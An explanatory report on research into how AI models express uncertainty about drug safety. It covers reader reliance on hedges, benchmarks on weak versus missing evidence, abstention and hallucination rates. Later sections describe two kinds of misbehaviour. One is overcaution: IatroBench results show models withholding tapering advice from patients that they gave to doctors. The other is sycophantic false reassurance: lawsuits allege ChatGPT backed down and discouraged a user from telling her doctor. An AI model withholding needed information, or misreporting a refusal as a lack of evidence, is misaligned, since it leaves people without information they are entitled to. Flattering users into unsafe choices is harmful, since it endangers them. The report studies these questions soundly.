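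In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Readers were most confident after "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

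A good explanation of why the evidence about a drug is weak takes more words than "I'm not sure", and the added length could restore some of the reader's confidence that the hedge removed.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the estimates where the two agreed. Both gaps narrowed, so readers had a better idea of which answers to doubt. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

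People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web, and they reported doing so for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. Participants in the simulation had only the model's explanation and their own knowledge.

### The wording, the language and the tone

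Small changes of wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few writers would expect "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" to differ by 16 points.

The same kind of phrase can also have a different effect in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 English and German, and 45 English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

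The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when they answered exam questions with confident phrases. They multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk that a reader relies on a confident wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models tested.

| Measure | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on confident phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
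| Confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is a rough estimate that combines geography questions with exam questions and assumes readers would rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. None of the participants in the experiment saw a complete answer.

GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and only about 4% of its English ones. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers better. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, and readers may have learned to treat them as a matter of style. If so, readers of a model that hedged constantly in English might eventually learn to ignore hedges too.

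Leaving out words of confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on answers that begin plainly, such as with "The answer is", even more than on openly confident ones. Similarly, Schneider and colleagues found that people respond to unlabelled evidence much as they do to evidence labelled "high" quality.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone in longer explanations. Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had put an error in most of the explanations and varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

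| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported significantly fewer errors when the tone was confident than when it was neutral, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The difference between the hedged and neutral tones was about 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports removing words like "definitely" more strongly than it supports adding words like "perhaps".

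The percentages for each tone probably include people who read explanations without an inserted error. Averaged over tones, readers reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. These average about 58%, which is higher than the percentage for any tone. Some of the extra errors that readers of hedged explanations reported may therefore have been false alarms.

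Readers were worst at noticing missing steps, which matters for drug questions. An answer has this kind of flaw if it discusses how psilocybin and lithium act but leaves out that no trial has combined them.

### Warnings about AI in general

Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath every conversation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with much fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the standard line. The other four groups first read cards describing the risks of language models, either in general or in health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce errors. All five groups then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

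| Average rating (1–5) | Standard line only | Fuller warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fuller warnings lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and warnings about health lowered it more than general ones. The researchers had expected people to become more confident about when to use AI, but their confidence was slightly lower, though not significantly. Explaining how models produce errors had no clear effect on trust or confidence.

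After reading the warnings, people who knew more about AI were more confident in their decisions than similar people who saw only the standard line, while people who dislike analytical thinking were less confident. The warnings also reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but did not significantly reduce it for emotional companionship.

The experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" is better than no warning, because every group was compared with people who saw that line. It also can't show whether the loss of trust was justified, because participants rated their attitudes but didn't have to identify wrong answers. The lack of change in participants' confidence in their own judgement isn't necessarily a failure, since it started at almost 4 out of 5 and may already have been too high.

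A more basic limitation of a general disclaimer is that it applies equally to every answer. The same line would appear under a warning about combining opioids with benzodiazepines, where the harm is well established, and under a guess about combining psilocybin with lithium. A reader who took the line seriously would doubt both and could ignore the better-supported warning. Fuller disclaimers can correct readers who overestimate how reliable chatbots are, but readers need information attached to each answer to know which answers to doubt.

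### Hedges placed on errors

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used a puzzle with no medical content. A person who could see the target pattern told an AI which piece to place, but the AI had to choose among several similar pieces. Then 210 people read recordings of these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

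With the AI's original messages, which were often vague, people accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones. When a precise description of the chosen piece was added, they still accepted 79% of right moves but only 57% of wrong ones.

Two more groups saw the same descriptions with hedges added to some. For one group, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they used the model's estimates of how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread widely across the pieces.

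| Move | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the group with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedges targeted by researchers** | | |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% | 74% |
| **Hedges from the model's own doubt** | | |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
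| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The targeted hedges worked almost exactly as hedges should. People who saw them accepted 34% of the hedged errors, down from 59%, and the small fall in their acceptance of right moves wasn't significant. They judged the moves about as well as people who could see the AI's board.

The model's own hedges distinguished poorly between right and wrong moves. They made people less likely to accept some wrong moves, but apparently reduced acceptance of right moves even more. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 37 points with targeted hedges, 22 with descriptions alone and 10 with the model's own hedges. The difference between the last two wasn't significant, so the study doesn't establish that the model's hedges were worse than none.

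These hedges were also particularly badly placed. Of the 42 moves the model was doubtful about, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since about 64% of all moves were wrong, hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. The result is good evidence that badly placed hedges don't help, but it doesn't show that a model can never place them well.

Nobody can target hedges this way in ordinary use, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong. For drug questions, a partial substitute is to base the hedge on the state of the research instead of the model's estimate of its own reliability. A model with access to a medical database could search for trials of psilocybin with lithium and describe what it found, even if it could not determine whether the combination is dangerous.

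### Doubt about the answer and gaps in the research

These experiments mostly vary how much doubt the model expresses about its answer. They use questions with known answers, or at least answers the researchers could score, so someone better informed could in principle resolve the doubt. On an unstudied question, a model might express near certainty that no trial exists and still have no basis for estimating how large the risk is.

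One confidence label can't express both of these. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people interpreted a chatbot's "confidence" in many ways, and one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. Someone who read "high confidence" beside "no study has found seizures" might therefore think the system had checked that the drug was safe.

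Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that wording can lead people to attribute an AI's uncertainty to the research. They asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear", 52% blamed conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41% of those who saw the first-person "I'm not sure". In the impersonal group, 7% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 21% of the first-person group.

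The difference is in the right direction but too small for a writer to rely on a hedge of two or three words. A few participants also thought the AI was avoiding liability, or that its makers had restricted what it could say about medicine. Anyone who reads a warning about lithium as legal caution has an excuse to ignore it. Kim and colleagues didn't test a statement like "Nobody has tested this combination", which is much more explicit than "It's not clear".

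Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, came closer to varying the state of the evidence. They asked 208 people to check eight claims with help from an AI, which gave a verdict, a percentage for its certainty and two documents it had used. For one group, the AI also explained its certainty by showing where the documents agreed or conflicted. A second group read reasons for the verdict, and a third got no explanation. Participants could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research.

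People in all three groups overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, regardless of whether the AI was right or how certain it was. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. This suggests that readers would value a description of the studies on a drug more than a statement of how sure the model is.

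The experiment always had two documents, which could disagree, so it resembles the case of a contested risk more than that of an unstudied question. No participant had to interpret a complete lack of evidence. Someone used to checking a chatbot's sources may not know whether an answer without sources means that the model failed to find any studies or that none exist.

The puzzle study also suggests that specific information can partly replace a hedge. The precise descriptions cut acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points, although the AI sounded just as confident. People could compare the description with what they had asked for. Similarly, "29 of 62 online reports described a seizure, and no trial has tested the combination" gives a reader more to judge than "I'm not sure", though a patient can't check it as easily as the colour of a puzzle piece.

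In Kim and colleagues' experiment, doubtful readers could find the right answer by searching the web. When a question has never been studied, a hedge that only prompts people to look elsewhere doesn't help them decide.

Hedges can also weaken good advice. People in these experiments accepted hedged answers less often, and nothing suggests that they would treat warnings differently. If a model writes "I'm not sure, but you should avoid psilocybin while taking lithium", some readers may discount the advice along with the estimate of seizure risk. The model should hedge only the seizure rate and state the advice plainly.

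## Can language models tell weak evidence from no evidence?

To describe the research on a drug accurately, a language model must recognise when the evidence is weak and when there is none. It may have to judge this from studies it is given or from what it learned in training. Researchers ran many of the relevant tests in 2025, on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than their scores.

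### Judging a set of studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked, for example, whether one treatment prevents more strokes than another. The models had to choose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

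The last two answers nearly match the distinction between weak and missing evidence. "Uncertain effect" was correct if the reviewers had analysed data on the question but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. "Insufficient data" was correct if no study had looked at that combination of treatment, comparison and outcome, or if the studies had too little data to analyse.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% of the questions right, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Guessing would get 20%. The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect". They often chose a more definite answer that looked plausible.

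The models were therefore better at noticing that the studies didn't address a question than that they were too weak to settle it. This is mildly encouraging for unstudied questions, because the "insufficient data" questions were fairly realistic. For these, the researchers supplied studies that tested the right treatments without reporting the outcome, or that compared the treatment with something else. Similarly, a model that searches for research on psilocybin with lithium will find plenty of psilocybin trials, none of which tested the combination.

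But MedEvidence leaves out the clearest cases of missing evidence, because it excludes reviews that found no valid studies. Its scores therefore don't measure what a model does when a search finds none.

Accuracy also depended on whether the individual studies matched the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every study matched and 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models are not sceptical enough of poor studies. The pattern remained when they told the models to consider each study's design, participants and level of evidence.

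This comparison is partly circular. The researchers counted a study as matching the review if DeepSeek V3, given only that study, reached the review's answer. The questions with no matching studies were therefore the ones DeepSeek V3 had already got wrong when given each study on its own. Besides scepticism, some of these questions may have tested the ability to combine inconclusive results, as in Altman and Bland's example of trials of clot-dissolving drugs.

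The models also had less information than the reviewers. They had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and abstracts often omit the flaws that would make a reviewer distrust a study.

### Answering from memory

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the abstracts of about 8,500 Cochrane reviews into questions with the answer "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". GPT-5 answered 67.8% of them correctly without seeing the abstracts.

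Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a rare answer, so the researchers also calculated an F1 score for each answer. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how often the model gives that answer when it is correct). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is low if either is low.

| Correct answer | Questions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
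|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| No | 2,309 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

GPT-5 answered "no evidence" slightly too often, which doesn't quite fit Wang and Chen's suggestion that it expresses uncertainty too rarely. Its recall of 0.37 in the table means that it identified about 390 of the 1,054 "no evidence" questions. Since its precision was 0.30, it gave that answer about 1,300 times, and in about 70% of those cases the answer key had a definite yes or no.

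Some of these apparent mistakes were probably errors in the answer key. When the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's questions and answers by hand, 86 fully matched the review and another 6 were partly correct. The key also used one label for reviews that found no studies and reviews that found only weak ones, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 confuses the two.

GPT-5 did worse when it had to describe the evidence. It chose the correct one of five levels of evidence quality for 38.8% of the reviews. The researchers also asked it whether each review had reported a discrepancy between randomised trials and observational studies, one way a risk can be contested. For the reviews that had reported one, GPT-5's F1 score was only 0.13.

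GPT-5 answered 59.1% of questions correctly when other papers had cited the review fewer than 10 times, and 79.1% when they had cited it more than 100 times. Frequently cited findings probably appear more often in the text that models learn from. Reviews that find too little evidence may also attract fewer citations, so part of the difference may come from GPT-5's trouble with "no evidence" questions. Under either explanation, its answers about obscure drug combinations are likely to be less reliable.

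When GPT-5 retried questions it had got wrong, it answered 79% correctly after reading the correct abstract, but only 23% after reading up to three other relevant abstracts from the medical database PubMed. Search is therefore most useful when somebody has already reviewed the exact question. When nobody has studied it, a model has to work from papers on related questions.

Wang and Chen also asked models to score the evidence behind heart-disease guidelines from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored recommendations based on several randomised trials just over 4 on average, and those based on limited data or expert opinion 3.6 to 3.8. The stronger evidence scored higher, but few readers would guess from a score of 3.7 that a recommendation might rest on opinion. The guidelines' wording may have helped the model, since they tend to use phrases like "is reasonable" for weaker recommendations.

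### Evidence grades inside a model

A model might contain information about the strength of evidence that it doesn't express in its answers. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, June 2026) tested this with 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Tayebi Arasteh gave each model thousands of short medical claims and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads, at the end of each claim. He then trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the evidence for a claim was graded high, moderate, low or very low. He also asked the models to state the grade directly.

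| Method | Correct grade (median across models) |
|---|---|
| Classifier reading the activations | 47.1% |
| Model's stated grade | 22.2% |
| Choosing one of four grades at random | 25% |

The figure for stated grades excludes six of the models because they didn't follow the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade. The other models' stated grades had almost no correlation with the correct ones.

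The classifier's accuracy is less impressive than it looks in the table, because a program that always answered "low" would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims. A better measure is how often the classifier could tell a claim with a particular grade from a claim without it. It did so about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the activations contained some information about the grade.

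Most of that information came from the wording of the claims. A classifier that only counted words and fragments of words scored 79% on the same measure, and adding the activations lowered its score. The smallest of the 22 models gave the best results, which would be strange if the activations reflected medical understanding. The classifier also failed when Tayebi Arasteh trained it on claims from two grading systems and tested it on a third. It had apparently learned how particular sources write, which helps little in judging a new claim about a drug.

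The grades were odd, which weakens the finding that models can't state them. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and each claim's grade depended on how its trial's risk of bias ranked among the others. A doctor who read only a one-sentence finding could hardly guess that ranking. Of the 513 claims graded "high", 396 described medical practices that a trial had later overturned, and they kept the grade they apparently had before the trial. A model that rated those claims low on today's evidence would have been marked wrong.

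The scale also couldn't be used to test whether models can tell evidence against a treatment from a lack of evidence. For claims from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, both grade D (recommended against) and the I statement (insufficient evidence) fell in the "very low" class, so beta carotene (a D) and multivitamins (an I statement) would get the same label. Only 122 claims came from the Task Force, so this hardly affected the overall scores, but it would be a serious fault in a tool meant to warn patients about unstudied drugs.

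### Does a model abstain for the right reason?

Abstention means declining to give a direct answer because none is available or the model doesn't know one. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some had no known answer, while others rested on a false assumption or left out a necessary fact. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5 mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight.

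The models did much better on questions with no known answer than on the other types. They almost always abstained on one set of these questions, but almost never did on a set of medical questions that omitted details about the patient. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

The good result is more relevant to unstudied drug questions, but it may not carry over to them. A question that nobody could ever answer is often easy to recognise from its wording, but "Is psilocybin safe with lithium?" looks just like a question about two drugs that researchers have tested together many times.

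The way a question is asked may also lead a model to abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three models true-or-false logic problems that all had an answer (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, 2025, revised 2026). When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. One model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

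Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which the models had abstained and removed the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But models that could solve about a third of these problems and guessed on the rest would get the same score. For the other two-thirds, "Unknown" may have fairly described the model's own knowledge.

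But when the researchers asked the models whether they had been unable to answer or the question was unanswerable, the models chose "unanswerable" at least 94.6% of the time. The correct answer would have been "I do not know". If they made the same mistake with drug questions, they could tell people that a well-studied risk had never been studied.

Two other results make this less worrying. The models chose "Unknown" much more often on logic problems where it was correct, so the option didn't make them abstain at random. On medical exam questions with four answers, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. A yes-or-no question about whether a drug is safe is closer in form to the logic problems than to the exam questions.

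Models can also fail to abstain after detecting that a question has no answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave the models maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of a set of difficult problems. By the end of the working, a classifier could predict from the models' activations whether the problem was solvable, with an accuracy above 80% for most models.

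The classifier's success is unsurprising, because some of the models had already written in their working that information was missing, but it is still useful in practice. The researchers prompted the model to abstain when its activations suggested that a problem was unsolvable. This raised abstention from 54% to 78% for the best model, and its accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than 2 points.

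### Missing facts about a patient

A doctor who lacks a fact about a patient can order a test. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (October 2026) described a way to train models to recognise when such a fact is missing. They showed a model the same case several times with different parts of the evidence missing and had it answer each version ten times. They then trained its confidence to match how often it had been right.

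In one case, a newborn had a swollen abdomen caused by Hirschsprung disease, in which nerve cells are missing from part of the bowel. Given only the medical history, the model Qwen3.5-9B was right 20% of the time, but its confidence was 96%. Training lowered its confidence to 50%. When the evidence included the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, the trained model's confidence was 97% and it was always right. Across four models and three sets of questions, the training reduced the average squared error of their confidence by 20–60%.

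In another test, the model had to combine facts from three paragraphs. Before training, its confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, even if the decisive one was still missing. With two of the three, its confidence on one type of question was 71%, although it was right only 6% of the time. Training lowered that confidence to 16%. Similarly, a model that read ten papers on psilocybin and ten on lithium could become more confident about the combination, even though none of the papers had tested it.

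The training doesn't cover cases where the research was never done. Every training case had a correct answer that the full evidence would reveal, so a model with low confidence could ask for more information. Asking a patient for more details can't fill a gap in the research.

### Guessing in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

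| Model | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | September | 4% |

These are large differences between leading models, but a low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

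A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. If it answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, 10% of its responses are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, at 79%.

Somebody knows the answer to each of these questions, so declining one means "I do not know". A model could learn exactly when to decline and still give the wrong kind of answer about psilocybin and lithium. The useful answer there is that searches have found no trial. The table compares what is missing in each test.

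| Test | What is missing | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| MedEvidence, "uncertain effect" | A clear result | The studies don't settle it |
| MedEvidence, "insufficient data" | Usable data on that comparison or outcome | These studies don't address it |
| AbstentionBench, "answer unknown" | An agreed answer | Nobody knows |
| Li and colleagues | Facts about the case | More information is needed |
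| AA-Omniscience | The model's own knowledge | I do not know |

A good score in one row is weak evidence of a good score in another. The most relevant row for an unstudied drug is "insufficient data", but it includes some questions that researchers had studied a little.

### Rating drugs and advising people who use them

Two studies from 2026 tested what models tell people about drugs, but both used much older models. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (Näslund, Ott and colleagues, 2026) compared the autumn 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 with 110 Swedish medical students. The model and the students rated how much each of 28 drugs harms its users, on a scale from 1 to 10.

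The students and ChatGPT both rated heroin, crack cocaine and fentanyl as the most harmful drugs. ChatGPT rated magic mushrooms, DMT and LSD as the least harmful, while the students chose snus (a tobacco product placed under the lip), laughing gas and cannabis. ChatGPT's ratings were closer than the students' to those of earlier expert panels.

This agreement doesn't show that ChatGPT can weigh evidence. As Näslund and colleagues point out, the model may have drawn on published expert rankings, including the panels' own. The panels also weren't fully independent of each other, because one senior researcher took part in all five.

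A single harm rating also combines the size of a harm with how much anyone knows about it, as the old pregnancy letters did. The survey told participants to skip drugs they didn't know, and about 12% of students skipped DMT. The skipped ratings at least show which drugs the students didn't know. ChatGPT rated its own knowledge of drug harms at 8.3 out of 10, while the students rated theirs at 5.8, but ChatGPT's one overall rating doesn't identify which drugs have little research.

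In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested four models' practical advice about wheel filters, which people use to remove particles and bacteria from crushed tablets before injecting them. They asked the models 12 questions in July 2025, compared the answers with information from harm reduction services, and scored each model out of 60.

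| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a smaller version based on Llama 3.3) | 22% |
| Llama 4 | 18% |

The two lowest-scoring models refused to explain how to use a filter. DeepSeek R1 also advised against filters, calling them "unreliable and unsafe", although studies have linked filters to fewer infections. ChatGPT-4o gave mostly good advice but recommended a syringe that is too small for many tablets.

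Missing information and completely wrong information both scored zero. A refusal therefore counted the same as a false warning, even though someone who gets a refusal can ask elsewhere and someone who believes the false warning may stop using filters. The two researchers who scored the answers also knew which model had written each one. This is unlikely to explain the large gap between the top two models and the others, but it could explain the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT.

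Filters are a fairly well-studied topic, so the test shows whether models can repeat established advice. It can't show whether they would say that nobody had studied a question. The four models are also more than a year old, and Choo and colleagues note that upgrades may quickly outdate such results.

### Why training might reward confident answers

Suppose a developer trains a model on exam questions and gives it one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and nothing by declining. It should therefore always guess, however unsure it is.

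Taking points away for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses c points and the model is right with probability p, guessing scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). When a mistake loses one point, as in the net score for AA-Omniscience, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When a mistake loses nine points, which may be more appropriate for a dangerous drug interaction, the threshold is 90%.

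There is some evidence that training has this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested copies of the language model Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. The model got better at abstaining on most types of question over the first two stages, when it learned from example answers and from preferences between answers. It got worse in the final stage, when it earned rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

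Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and sometimes gave a definite answer even when their working contained doubts. The researchers suspect that the reward favours definite answers, but they didn't test this by changing the reward.

The autumn 2026 results show that reasoning models don't have to guess. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis credits the model's gains on its overall index partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), so developers now also have a commercial reason to reduce guessing.

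Rewarding a model more often for abstaining wouldn't be enough to teach it the difference between its own ignorance and a gap in the research. Ling and colleagues point out that a model may abstain because a problem is too hard for it or because the problem has no answer, and that the two responses can look the same in training and earn the same reward. A developer would have to reward "I do not know" and "no study has tested this" separately, and would need questions that are known to be untested.

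Empty Cochrane reviews, which MedEvidence left out, could supply some of those questions, because the reviewers recorded how they searched and that they found nothing. Developers would have to repeat the searches first, since somebody may have run the missing trial after the review came out.

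## What should a model say in each of the three cases?

A language model can harm someone who asks about a drug by making the drug sound safer than it is, or by withholding information the person needs. The families of two people who died allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave false reassurance. A 2026 benchmark found signs of withholding in all five models it could compare.

### Two lawsuits over false reassurance

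Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025. A mix of alcohol, Xanax and kratom had probably stopped his breathing, according to a toxicology report cited in Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death*. Xanax is a benzodiazepine, and kratom is a plant product whose main active compounds act on opioid receptors.

His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT told him it was safe to take kratom with Xanax (CBS News, *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*). They also allege that on the day he died, ChatGPT warned him that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines is "how people stop breathing". In the same conversation, it allegedly recommended Xanax for the nausea that kratom was causing him and didn't tell him to get medical help as his symptoms worsened (PPC Land, *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT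 drug advice killed their son*, 2026).

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after reducing her dose of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. Her parents sued in October. They allege that ChatGPT planned how she would reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor and praised her for declining a blood test, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The complaint says the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents allege that the reduction contributed to her death, but no court had ruled on that claim by late October.

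The US label for lamotrigine warns that stopping abruptly may cause more seizures, and calls for a gradual reduction over at least two weeks. The alleged plan was longer than that. But a slow reduction still leaves a person with epilepsy unprotected once the drug is gone, so the plan's slow pace doesn't show that it was safe.

OpenAI said in both cases that the person had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also told CBS News that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

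Both lawsuits mainly concern known risks. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT described the danger to Nelson correctly and then gave advice that ignored it, rather than mistaking a gap in the research for evidence of safety. His parents also allege that it backed down when he objected, and that earlier warnings were no longer in the part of the conversation it could use. A model therefore needs to repeat a serious warning whenever its advice depends on that warning, even if the person has already heard it.

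Nelson's parents want the court to order hard-coded refusals for questions about illegal drugs. That rule would have prevented the alleged recommendation, but it could also keep a model from warning other users that the mixture can stop their breathing.

### Withholding and IatroBench

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios in which the helpful answer was likely to conflict with a model's safety training. Each model answered each scenario ten times. In 22 pairs of scenarios, the same problem came once from a patient and once from a doctor.

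For each scenario, Gringras, a physician, listed six to eight items that a good answer should include. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, then checked a sample of the answers against the lists. The table gives the results for eight of the pairs and five of the models, with half credit for partly covering an item.

| What the answer should include | Patient's version | Doctor's version |
|---|---|---|
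| Items likely to trigger a model's caution, such as a schedule for reducing a drug | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Other items, such as a warning against stopping suddenly | 71.2% | 72.9% |

This pattern suggests that the models could have given patients more information than they did. But the two versions also differed in wording and in some clinical details, so the patient's identity may not explain the whole gap.

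The size of the gap depends on which model does the scoring. Answers were also scored from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions, and patients' answers averaged 0.38 points worse than doctors' when Claude scored them. The gap was 0.22 when Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored them and 0.07 with GPT-5.2, and the GPT-5.2 gap is small enough to be chance. For Claude's answers alone, the gap was 0.65 when Claude scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did.

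Nine of the scenarios are about harm reduction for people who can't or won't use formal care, but the main results pool them with the rest. In the pair about injecting drugs, GPT-5.2 gave blank answers to five of the doctor's ten requests and answered all ten of the patient's. Nearly all of its blank answers had reached the length limit, so caution may not have been the reason. The benchmark is better evidence about medical questions in general than about illegal drugs.

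Its main example involves a patient who has taken Xanax daily for three years and has ten days' supply left. The psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe it, and the next appointment is six weeks away. In all five scored answers, Claude refused to give the patient a schedule for tapering off the drug, but it gave one to the doctor every time. It did warn the patient that stopping suddenly is dangerous and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription.

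Claude scored the refusals 2 out of 4 for harmful omission. Gemini scored them all 0, because its rules capped any answer with at least one practical way forward at 1. Two physicians using the same rules also gave a similar refusal 0.

The refusal seems more defensible than a score of 2 suggests. No guideline supports the ten-day schedule in the benchmark's reference answer, which itself describes ten days as too short for a safe taper. The Wan family is suing because a chatbot allegedly supplied this kind of schedule. The patient most needed more of the drug and a doctor to supervise any reduction, and the refusals did explain how to look for both.

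A model that withholds information should say so. If it answers "there isn't enough information" when it means "I won't tell you", the patient may conclude that nobody knows how to come off Xanax safely.

### What developers ask of their models

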